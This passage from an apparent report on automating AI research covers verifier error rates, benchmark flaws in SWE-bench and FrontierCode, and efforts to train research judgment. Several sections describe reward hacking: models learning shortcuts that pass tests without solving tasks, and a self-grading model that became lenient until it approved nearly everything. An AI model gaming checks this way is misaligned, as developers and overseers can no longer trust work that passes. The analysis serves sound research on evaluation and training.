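A different correction, tested on competition tasks, ran about 10% of the groups of solutions for real and used the results to continually adjust the scale of the predictions and the weight given to them. Training a 9-billion-parameter agent on real results alone took 1,174 GPU-hours, and the agent reached an average percentile of 18.8 on human leaderboards. Training on predictions alone took 330 hours but reached only 16.1. Training on predictions with corrections took 349 hours and reached 21.6, the highest of the three.

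Which experiments are used for the correction also matters. In LM2LM, running the highest-rated proposals gave the average gain of 17.06. Running random proposals at the same three points gave 10.84, which was worse than spending the extra 100 runs on random experiments before training began (14.76). A random choice can miss overrated proposals that are about to become common, and a single unrepresentative result can skew the predictor's ratings. In one case, replacing part of a model's attention mechanism happened to help on one training task. GPT-6 Sol began to reward the change, which eventually made up 53% of the test proposals for that design, even though it hurt results there on average.

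### Small models and single proposals

The largest model in the LM2LM tests had 486 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested transfer between settings using pretraining models of roughly 100 to 190 million. Records from small models helped predict results for other small models. Neither study tested whether such records help with models a thousand times larger, where some changes become much more valuable and others stop working. A company could add a few large runs to the records, but each would cost far more than the whole LM2LM project.

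The proposer was also limited to working from a library of about 40 known mechanisms for ordinary language models, such as how the learning rate falls or how a model divides its parameters among layers. It could combine them, set their numerical values and suggest variants, but it could not change the training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of recent efficiency gains.

Each proposal was a single change to a fixed starting recipe, and Lin and colleagues say they did not study full research campaigns. In a campaign, a researcher would adopt the best change, look for improvements to the new recipe, and notice when a line of work had stopped producing improvements. Gains measured one at a time may not add up, because two changes can fix the same weakness. The reward also depends only on the immediate gain, so a failed experiment is not rewarded for revealing which direction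 to try next.

Finally, the proposer learned from models stronger than itself. GPT-6 Sol judged its proposals and GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, whereas a company training its best model has no stronger one to use. This may not be a serious obstacle, since judging a proposal can be easier than thinking of one, and the trained proposer surpassed GPT-6 Sol's average. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same base model as both agent and predictor, and their agents still improved. However, those agents had only 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were data-science competitions, in which a real run costs far less than training a language model from scratch.

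## What if work passes the check but is not good?

The calculations for rejection sampling were based on a check that is always right. A real check can pass wrong work (a false positive) or fail correct work (a false negative). Both errors affect the quality of the training data, and false positives do the most damage on the hardest tasks.

### How many kept examples are correct

Let s be the solve rate, as before. Let t be the share of correct attempts that pass the check, and f the share of incorrect attempts that pass. Out of all attempts, a fraction s·t are correct and pass, while (1 − s)·f are incorrect and pass. The developer keeps both kinds, so the share of kept examples that are correct is

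s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f).

Suppose a check passes all correct work and 2% of incorrect work. Of 1,000 attempts at a task with s = 0.5, it passes 500 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones, so 98% of the kept examples are correct. At s = 0.01, it passes 10 correct ones and about 20 incorrect ones, and the share falls to 34%. Similarly, most people who test positive for a rare disease may be healthy even when the test is rarely wrong. The table gives the share of kept examples that are correct for other values of s and f, with t = 1.

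| Solve rate s | f = 0.1% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 5% | 1% |

A developer who looks only at the cost per kept example could conclude that the flawed check saves money. At $0.011 per attempt and s = 0.01, a kept example costs $1.10 with a perfect check and $0.37 with the flawed one, because three times as many attempts pass. A correct example still costs $1.10, and the developer can't tell which of the examples that passed the flawed check are correct.

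False positives also let impossible tasks through the filters that developers use to remove them. DeepSeek kept a generated task if its model passed at least once in 100 attempts. With f = 0.02, an impossible task would have an 87% chance of getting through such a filter, and every example kept from it would be wrong.

False negatives matter less for data quality. If the check fails half of all correct work, the share of passing work that is correct falls from 98% to 96% at s = 0.5 and from 34% to 20% at s = 0.01. The bigger problem is that the developer needs twice as many attempts to get each correct example.

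Requiring each attempt to pass several sets of tests by different writers can reduce f. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests having multiple AIs write the tests. If two sets each pass 2% of incorrect work and their errors are independent, only 0.04% passes both, and at s = 0.01 the share of passing work that is correct rises from 34% to 96%. But two models trained on similar text may misread an unclear request in the same way. If half of the incorrect work that passes the first set also passes the second, that share rises only to 50%. More sets also reject more correct work. If three sets each independently pass 90% of correct work, 73% of it passes all three.

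### Why training makes false positives more common

If f stayed fixed, reinforcement learning could tolerate a fairly inaccurate check. The average reward would be f + (t − f)s, which rises with the solve rate as long as correct work passes more often than incorrect work. The check's errors would slow learning without changing its direction.

But f is an average over many kinds of incorrect work. An ordinary mistake usually fails, while a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes every time. Training makes whatever passes more likely, so work that passes makes up a growing share of the incorrect work, and f rises. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure, becomes common in this way even if the model does not intend it.

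Suppose a task has s = 0.01, and 2% of the incorrect attempts use a shortcut that always passes, while the rest always fail. If training makes all passing attempts more common by the same factor until no attempts fail, the pass rate rises from 3% to 100%. The solve rate rises from 1% to 34%, but the other 66% of attempts now use the shortcut, and f has gone from 0.02 to 1. Every attempt now gets the same reward, so further training on this task cannot remove the shortcut. In practice the shortcut might become even more common, since it may work on many tasks that each need a different solution.

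*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured an extreme case, in which a model graded its own answers. During training, the model's reward came from its own yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist of requirements. Over 400 training steps, that reward increased while the model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check, such as a length limit or a required word. The model could increase its reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and it grew more lenient until it said yes to almost everything.

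Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model's grading on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too much. This requires correct labels, and needing them is part of what the developer hoped to avoid. A separate, fixed verifier cannot become more lenient, but a model can still learn what the verifier overrates. This happened when Lin and colleagues left their predictor of experimental results uncorrected. If a model that has learned to exploit a check then grades or writes tasks for its successor, it can pass the error on.

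Hiding the tests from the model prevents the simplest tricks. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects, the model does not see the tests that will grade its fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version in which the model also has no network access and Epoch deletes each project's later history, where the model could have looked up the human fix. These precautions take little effort. In reinforcement learning, though, training still rewards the model for anything that passes the hidden tests, so over thousands of attempts it can learn to exploit a gap in tests it has never seen.

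A developer can detect this by keeping a second set of tests out of training. If the pass rate rises on the first set but not on the second, the model is probably exploiting the first. This method requires extra tests that never produce a reward, and it will miss any weakness that both sets share.

### Passing tests and being merged

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to their code. Merging a PR means adopting the change into the project. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of the changes passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

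Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model doing as well as the human changes would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

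These figures give a rough estimate of f if a change counts as correct only when it could be merged. The five models each attempted 95 tasks and passed 56% of the time. Subtracting the 24 points leaves 32% of attempts that could be merged. If the tests rejected no mergeable changes, the other 68% of attempts were unacceptable. Since 24 of those 68 points passed, f is about 35%. That is far above the 2% in the example, though SWE-bench's tests were never meant to check everything a maintainer cares about.

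Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The last group fails only by the stricter standard, but a developer who trains on everything that passes the check will train on all three groups.

METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one try, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers reviewed the changes without the automatic tests they normally run, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

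If training against tests makes f rise, the gap between passing and merging should widen from one model to the next. METR's evidence for this is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where changes that passed the tests didn't work properly. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by contrast, was mostly in code quality.

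### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked at the opposite error, where good work fails the check. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of these problems.

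In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked additional behaviour that the description did not cover. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

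The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones. Epoch AI, which had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit because METR's sample was small and its maintainers judged only changes that models had written, many of which may have been wrong anyway.

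In training, a test that requires an unstated name gives almost no reward for correct work. Attempts would pass only by guessing the name or remembering it, and whenever one did, GRPO would teach the model to avoid the good solutions in the same group that failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, apparently because it remembered the project's release notes. The Anthropic and Google models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce details of some problems or their human fixes.

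Work can pass the check without being good in automated AI research as well as in programming. If an automated researcher proposes new training data that happens to contain a benchmark's answers, the resulting model will score higher on that benchmark without being more capable. If the experiment measures only the benchmark score, the proposal will count as a success, and training will reward more proposals like it.

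OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249.

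The two reviews differed most over tests that were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. AI reviewers can find many faulty tasks cheaply, but in this audit they were less likely than the engineers to identify the fault that lets bad work into training data.

Human review is hard to scale. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Alibaba's Qwen team generated about 800,000 software tasks, and reviewing each one three times, at an hour per review, would take about 1,200 years of full-time work. A company could instead have people review a random sample. This would show how common each fault is and whether the AI reviewers are missing it, but it would not identify the faulty tasks outside the sample. Even thorough review leaves errors. OpenAI created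 SWE-bench Verified by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500.

### Grading more than correctness

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, other programs check whether the change touches only the files it should, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

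Several methods address errors described above. If the AI writes its own tests, they must fail on the original, broken code, which rules out tests that pass whatever the code does. A language model adjusts the graders' tests to fit the names in a submission, so that a correct solution does not fail because it names a function differently. Before using a task, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and writes an unusual but valid one to see if the rubric wrongly rejects it.

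A rubric that averages its criteria can still reward incomplete work. Dash and colleagues show that averaging separate verdicts on each requirement reduces the effect of a grader's random errors, provided the errors are mostly independent, but also gives partial credit to answers that should get none. Suppose a task has five requirements and the grader is right about each one 95% of the time. An answer that meets four of them scores 0.77 out of 1 on average, although it has failed the task. A longer checklist does not fix this, and averaging does not correct for a grader that consistently approves bad work.

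Partial credit is also useful because it lets a model learn from tasks on which no attempt fully succeeds. Dash and colleagues' checklists raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points when a separate model did the grading. FrontierCode gives partial credit only to submissions that meet every criterion a maintainer would insist on, and scores the rest zero. This prevents a readable but broken program from earning a good score, but it doesn't show which of two failed submissions came closer to passing.

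Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors, but describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks have. Each task took its author more than 40 hours, or over 6,000 hours for the first 150. At that rate, a company could write rubrics for an evaluation or a small set of training tasks, but not for hundreds of thousands of tasks. It could have models write the rubrics, but would then need a way to check them.

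Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that a submission must meet. Some of these criteria test whether the AI did the obvious remaining work. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a good programmer fixes both. A test based only on the user's report would pass a change that fixed only the reported bug.

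Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, so 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge that share of the model's changes. The eight models in Cognition's comparison were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. Stricter grading may have revealed differences that the older version missed, but the tasks also became larger, which may explain part of the change.

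Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project adopted. An AI agent auditing the tasks found a security flaw in one project's adopted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

Formal proof brings f closest to zero. Unless the checker has a bug, Lean and Verus accept only valid proofs, however many attempts a model makes. The main difficulties are writing a precise specification and finding a proof. Finding a proof is quickly getting easier. Anthropic reports that its November models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

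A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to notice if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a program that removes duplicates from training data requires that no two documents in the output be identical. A program that deletes all but one document meets this requirement, and a model could prove that it does. Requiring the program to keep every distinct document would rule that out, but it would also forbid removing any of a thousand copies of an article that differ only by a comma, which the developer may have wanted to remove.

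The harm a bad specification does in training depends on what the model is given. In Wilf and colleagues' experiment, the solver received the formal specification, so a valid program for an odd specification was still a good example of following the task as specified. If the model instead receives a request in ordinary English, and the formal specification omits part of it, training can reward the model for ignoring that part.

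Much of AI research has no complete formal specification. An engineer might find it useful to have a proof that a fast version of a training program computes the same thing as a slow one. But the proof would not show that either version produces a better model, because that depends on the data, on how the model behaves after training, and on what its developers mean by better.

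## Can research judgment be trained without a clear check?

A researcher who has to choose between two projects can't run a test suite to see which is better. The fifth premise of the argument from cheap verification is that choices like this do not delay the rest of AI research. For now, people make these choices. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. To hand these choices to AI, a company would need a way to train research judgment, and several groups looked for a training signal in 2026.

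### Why good choices are hard to recognise

It may take months to find out whether a research idea is good. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* predicts that AI companies will use reinforcement learning on the whole process anyway, from idea to code to experiment to result. It also notes that the outcomes showing which ideas are good are sparse and come long after the ideas.

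Even when the outcome of a research choice is known, it also depends on execution, since a bug can make a good idea fail and careful tuning can make a mediocre one work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reduce this problem by having Claude Opus 4.8 write the code for everyone. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience to attempt research tasks with fixed limits on time and computing. Differences in results then come mostly from which experiments each person or model chose to run. However, the tasks come with a score, so participants don't have to decide which problem is worth solving.

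A laboratory also rarely learns what the project it turned down would have produced. Even if it ran both projects, one comparison would prove little. Suppose that projects in one direction succeed 60% of the time and those in another 40%. The formula for seed noise, n = 8σ²/δ², applies here too. With σ² = 0.24 and δ = 0.2, the laboratory would need 48 projects in each direction to establish the difference. It can repeat a small training run that many times, but not a six-month project.

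Reinforcement learning can tolerate this much noise if it has thousands of attempts to learn from. But a long project involves hundreds of choices and produces one result, which gives very little information about each choice. No company has thousands of completed projects of that length.

Asking experts in advance avoids the wait, but their opinions can change once someone tries the ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two studies in which experts first judged AI-written research ideas to be more novel than human ones. After researchers carried out both kinds, the overall rating of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. Excitement ratings fell by 1.76 points for the AI ideas and rose slightly for the human ones.

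### The case that AI lacks taste

Greenblatt wrote in the March 2026 essay for Redwood Research that AIs had quite bad taste in many fields, and that their taste was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. Greenblatt uses "taste" to mean good instincts and reasonable decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety-research projects, the biggest obstacle was that the AIs made somewhat bad choices or rated something as good when it wasn't. On the large software projects, a person who knew little about the work could often spot the mistakes.

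Greenblatt tentatively suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it transfers poorly between fields. If so, taste would improve only as fast as pretraining in fields where reinforcement learning is difficult. Greenblatt thought pretraining was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

A sceptic can make a strong case that research judgment can't be trained without a clear check. Training on checkable work makes agents better at carrying out experiments, but carrying out the wrong experiments wastes computer time. As agents get better at everything else, the choice of experiment determines more of the result. Any quick signal for judgment has to come from opinion, and a model trained hard on opinions learns to write proposals that people or other models like, whether or not the research is worth doing.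 Only the real outcome of a research project avoids this problem, and it takes too long and costs too much to obtain.

One part of this argument has weakened since March. Greenblatt thought that unusually fast progress in pretraining might remove the obstacle, and OpenAI's measurements on its own code suggest that this happened in 2026. But a model can get much better at predicting code without getting better at choosing projects, and models' judgment still fell short in tests from the second half of the year.

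In one of these tests, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make mistakes independently, two people who are each right with probability r agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 53% then means that r is about 0.62, so even an experienced researcher would be wrong on about 38% of the pairs.

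Baig and colleagues improved these labels by having researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs. They then kept only the comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the remaining 92 comparisons, they estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. With so few comparisons, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

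Kanke's study tested proposals by running the experiments instead of asking for opinions about them. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, and ranked them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results. The proposers' top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the proposer wrote down first did about as well. Proposers tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them in roughly the same order.

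The proposers also predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions. The study did not compare the proposers with human researchers, who might rank their own ideas just as poorly. The auditors had also seen the outcomes, so their judgment of each experiment's value partly reflects how well it turned out.

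### Training on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues used citations as the training signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which first appeared in March 2026. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million scientific preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model reads both titles and abstracts, picks the paper it expects to have more citations, and is trained with GRPO using a reward for correct picks. The citation counts already exist, so checking an answer takes almost no work.

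In the tests, a pick counts as correct only if the model makes the same pick when the order of the two papers is swapped, so random guessing scores 25%. Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Training also improved the model's results on papers published after its training data ended. The model got better at predicting which of two machine-learning conference submissions had the higher review scores, improving from 76.8% to 88.5%. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when the two papers shared an author or a topic, so the model had learned more than which subjects are popular.

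Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other one, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In 81.5% of cases, a majority of three other language models chose the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas over those of the same model before training.

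Most of that improvement did not depend on the citations. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge without its citation training, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time. An even split would be 50%, so almost three-quarters of the advantage came from training with an ordinary language model's preferences as the reward. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The language models that voted may also favour the same kind of proposal as the model that gave the rewards.

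The judge also has an easier task than a researcher choosing a project. It reads the abstract of a finished paper, which often includes the results, while a researcher has to choose before there are any results. And because every pair consists of released papers, the data contains few of the failed projects that a researcher with good judgment would have avoided.

Citations measure how a research community responded, which is related to quality but also depends on fashion, timing and publicity. In Yang and colleagues' terms, chance differences in who cited whom are noise, which largely cancels out over 720,341 pairs. A general preference for fashionable topics is a bias, and a model trained on it will propose more fashionable topics.

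### Training on decisions that split two runs

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to see what the rejected option would have produced. AI agents often attempt the same task several times, and two attempts sometimes proceed alike up to some point and then diverge. If one succeeds and the other fails, the record shows which direction worked. The paper also uses single runs in which an agent tried one approach, hit an observable failure and recovered with another. It turns these decisions, called forks, into 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. For each question, a model sees the record up to the fork and picks one of two directions.

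In one research question, an agent has to repair a small language model whose table of word representations has the wrong values. It can retrain the table and leave the rest of the model unchanged, or search for a single number to rescale the table by. The run that retrained the table reached a loss of 7.38, while the run that rescaled it got no lower than 10.15.

The two runs may still differ in how well the agent did the work after the fork. To limit this, Pan and colleagues kept a question only if four other models all agreed with the label after seeing the complete record. They also dropped questions that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone. Only 10.8% of 4,657 candidate forks survived. Two human reviewers saw summaries of the outcomes for a sample of questions, and when they had a clear preference, they agreed with the label 170 times out of 172. The labels are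 therefore reliable, but the filter favours decisions whose consequences are obvious afterwards, and many important research decisions never have such obvious consequences.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 59.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was visible before the fork, but only 21.0%, no better than guessing, when it took a completed check or further work to justify the better option. Giving two of the models more time to reason did not help.

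Pan and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the engineering questions. One copy, the teacher, was told which option had worked and wrote out its reasoning. A second copy, the student, learned to reason the same way without being told the answer. On questions from tasks it had not trained on, the student scored 47.9%, up from 30.0% before training.

Pan and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice by having the student write advice for an agent working on 41 software tasks. The agent solved 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% when the advice was always correct. They did not try advice from the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. The advice also depended on earlier runs of the same tasks, which had shown where the difficult decisions were, and a researcher starting a new project has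 no such runs to draw on.

Of the attempts to train judgment on existing records, this one comes closest to measuring good work, because the label depends on what happened rather than on who liked the idea. But the label inherits any faults in the final check. The engineering tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI considers about 30% of that benchmark broken, so some forks may reward a good guess about a hidden test. Another limitation is that the agents were given their goals, as was LM2LM, which learned to propose training recipes from measured and predicted results.

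### Training on one researcher's preferences

Two papers from autumn 2026 describe attempts to learn the taste of particular people. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored research proposals on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality. Their system starts with general weights for these criteria, adjusts them for each researcher, and adds rules for cases that fixed weights can't capture. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it.

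The personalised system scored 0.693 out of 1 on the test comparisons, while the general weights and rules alone scored 0.680. With only 70 comparisons, that is a difference of about one. GPT-5.5 with a researcher's 15 choices in its prompt scored 0.479. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the general model, which Fan and colleagues had built using other language models' judgments of later evidence about how research turned out.

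*TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, and so did three language models. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as rewards to train a small model that writes ideas. One researcher preferred the small model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an old model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, the small model would have won at least 36 of the 60 comparisons about 8% of the time.

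The model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly, and the model trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 74.7% of the same pairs correctly. But a model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered only 54.4% of the first researcher's pairs correctly and 45.8% of the second's. Part of this difference may come from the inputs, because the models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review. Still, it is a reason for caution about evaluations in which only language models judge the ideas, like that of Tong and colleagues.

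Gu and colleagues supplemented predicted preferences with a separate language model that deducted points for ideas that were infeasible, unoriginal or based on invented facts. They tested the effect of these deductions with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models whose preferences they had learned to predict. Terra preferred the full method's ideas to those produced by training without the deductions in 69 of 76 comparisons. The predictor had learned Terra's preferences from existing ideas, and training without the deductions produced new ideas that the predictor overrated.

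Both papers deliberately measure agreement with opinion, which may be what a researcher wants from a helpful assistant. But agreement is a flawed signal of good research because researchers disagree with each other. Fan and colleagues found two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, and if one proposal in such a pair is better, one of the researchers chose the worse one. An AI company could imitate the people with the best record, but it would have to identify them from the same slow and noisy outcomes.

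### An experiment with 14 requirements

Judgment may look impossible to check partly because AI is still bad at it. In an August 2026 experiment that supports this possibility, a researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at the same task. The task was to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper, in which two programs argue over which handwritten digit a picture shows. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which decides which program is right after seeing only six pixels.

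The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. Graded pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, so progress was measurable about three years before the pass-or-fail result changed. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. Later models came close but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

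The researcher argues that in 2023 this task would have looked unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have scored them about the same. Once models could do parts of the task, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones, which gave GRPO the differences it needs to learn.

The result is from a single task. A more basic weakness in the comparison with research judgment is that the researcher could list 14 requirements because the 2018 paper already described a successful experiment. Someone had already chosen the question, and a reproduction is correct if it does what the original did. Requirements for choosing a good project could include a clear question, a fair comparison and an affordable first test. These would rule out bad proposals, but a proposal could meet all of them and still not be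 worth doing.

For choosing research, the closest equivalent is to give partial credit for proposals that resemble what people later did. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and collected over 90,000 proposals. It compared these with the papers each field published in 2026, separately scoring features such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. On average, the proposals matched the human papers 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

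Newer models did not score higher on this scale, which is some evidence against the idea that judgment is improving unnoticed. Given only a description of the field of machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 4.32% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 1.36%, compared with 13.56% for the human papers. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, so this is a weak test of how the best models have changed.

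Matching the human papers is also a doubtful goal, because a model with better taste than people would propose different research. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals without telling them who had written each one. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were weaker ideas and not overlooked opportunities, though the ratings are again opinions about research that nobody has done.

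### Running more experiments instead

An AI company can make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. In Kanke's study, a model working alone proposed five experiments and other agents carried them out, for an average of $15.31, or about $3 per experiment. At that price, a company can run all five and has little reason to rank them. Greenblatt likewise made up for poor taste by having AIs do projects much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work.

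How far this goes depends on the cost of an experiment. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, and one in 50 of an agent's. The table shows the average cost, for each, of finding an idea that works.

| Cost per experiment | Expert (1 in 5) | Agent (1 in 50) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $15 | $150 |
| $640 | $3,200 | $32,000 |
| $1 million | $5 million | $50 million |

The agent always spends ten times as much as the expert. A frontier company would hardly notice the difference on small experiments, but for large training runs it would be better off with the expert's judgment. Greenblatt similarly argues that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts requires taste at least as good as theirs. In March 2026, such taste seemed at least several years away at the rate of progress then.

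The agent also has to come up with a good idea eventually, and further attempts may only repeat earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues made their groups of proposers up to 17 times larger, but the match with human research levelled off well below the human level. In Kanke's study, 44% of the experiments also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written, and only about 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

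Search works best when people have already chosen a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure these behaviours, so the agents could try a method, see the scores and try another. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted. But people decided that these ten problems matter and that the benchmarks measure them well enough.

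People can also keep supplying the judgment while AI speeds up the rest of the research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends this approach and lists tasks that take up much of a researcher's time, such as writing code from instructions, monitoring experiments and looking for bugs. Developers can create many examples and rewards for each task, or record how their own researchers do it. Greenblatt expected large benefits from a person spending 15 minutes a day advising an AI on a big software project, although AIs were not very good at using such advice. With faster experiments, researchers would also learn sooner whether a choice was good, which would produce more data on judgment each year.

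### Transfer from checkable work

A company would need much less data on judgment if practice on checkable tasks also improved judgment. The evidence on this is mixed. Baig and colleagues found Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol close to chance at judging safety proposals, even though both were then among the best models at checkable agent work. But GPT-5.6 Sol came first on Pan and colleagues' forks, which are decisions within checkable tasks. Across 11 models, fork scores correlated at 0.63 with SWE-bench Verified scores, though with so few models the true correlation could be almost anything from 0 to 0.9.

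Judgment learned in one field seems to carry over partly to others. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2%, so most of the possible gain required data from physics. This roughly fits Greenblatt's view of taste, although predicting citations is a narrow test of it.

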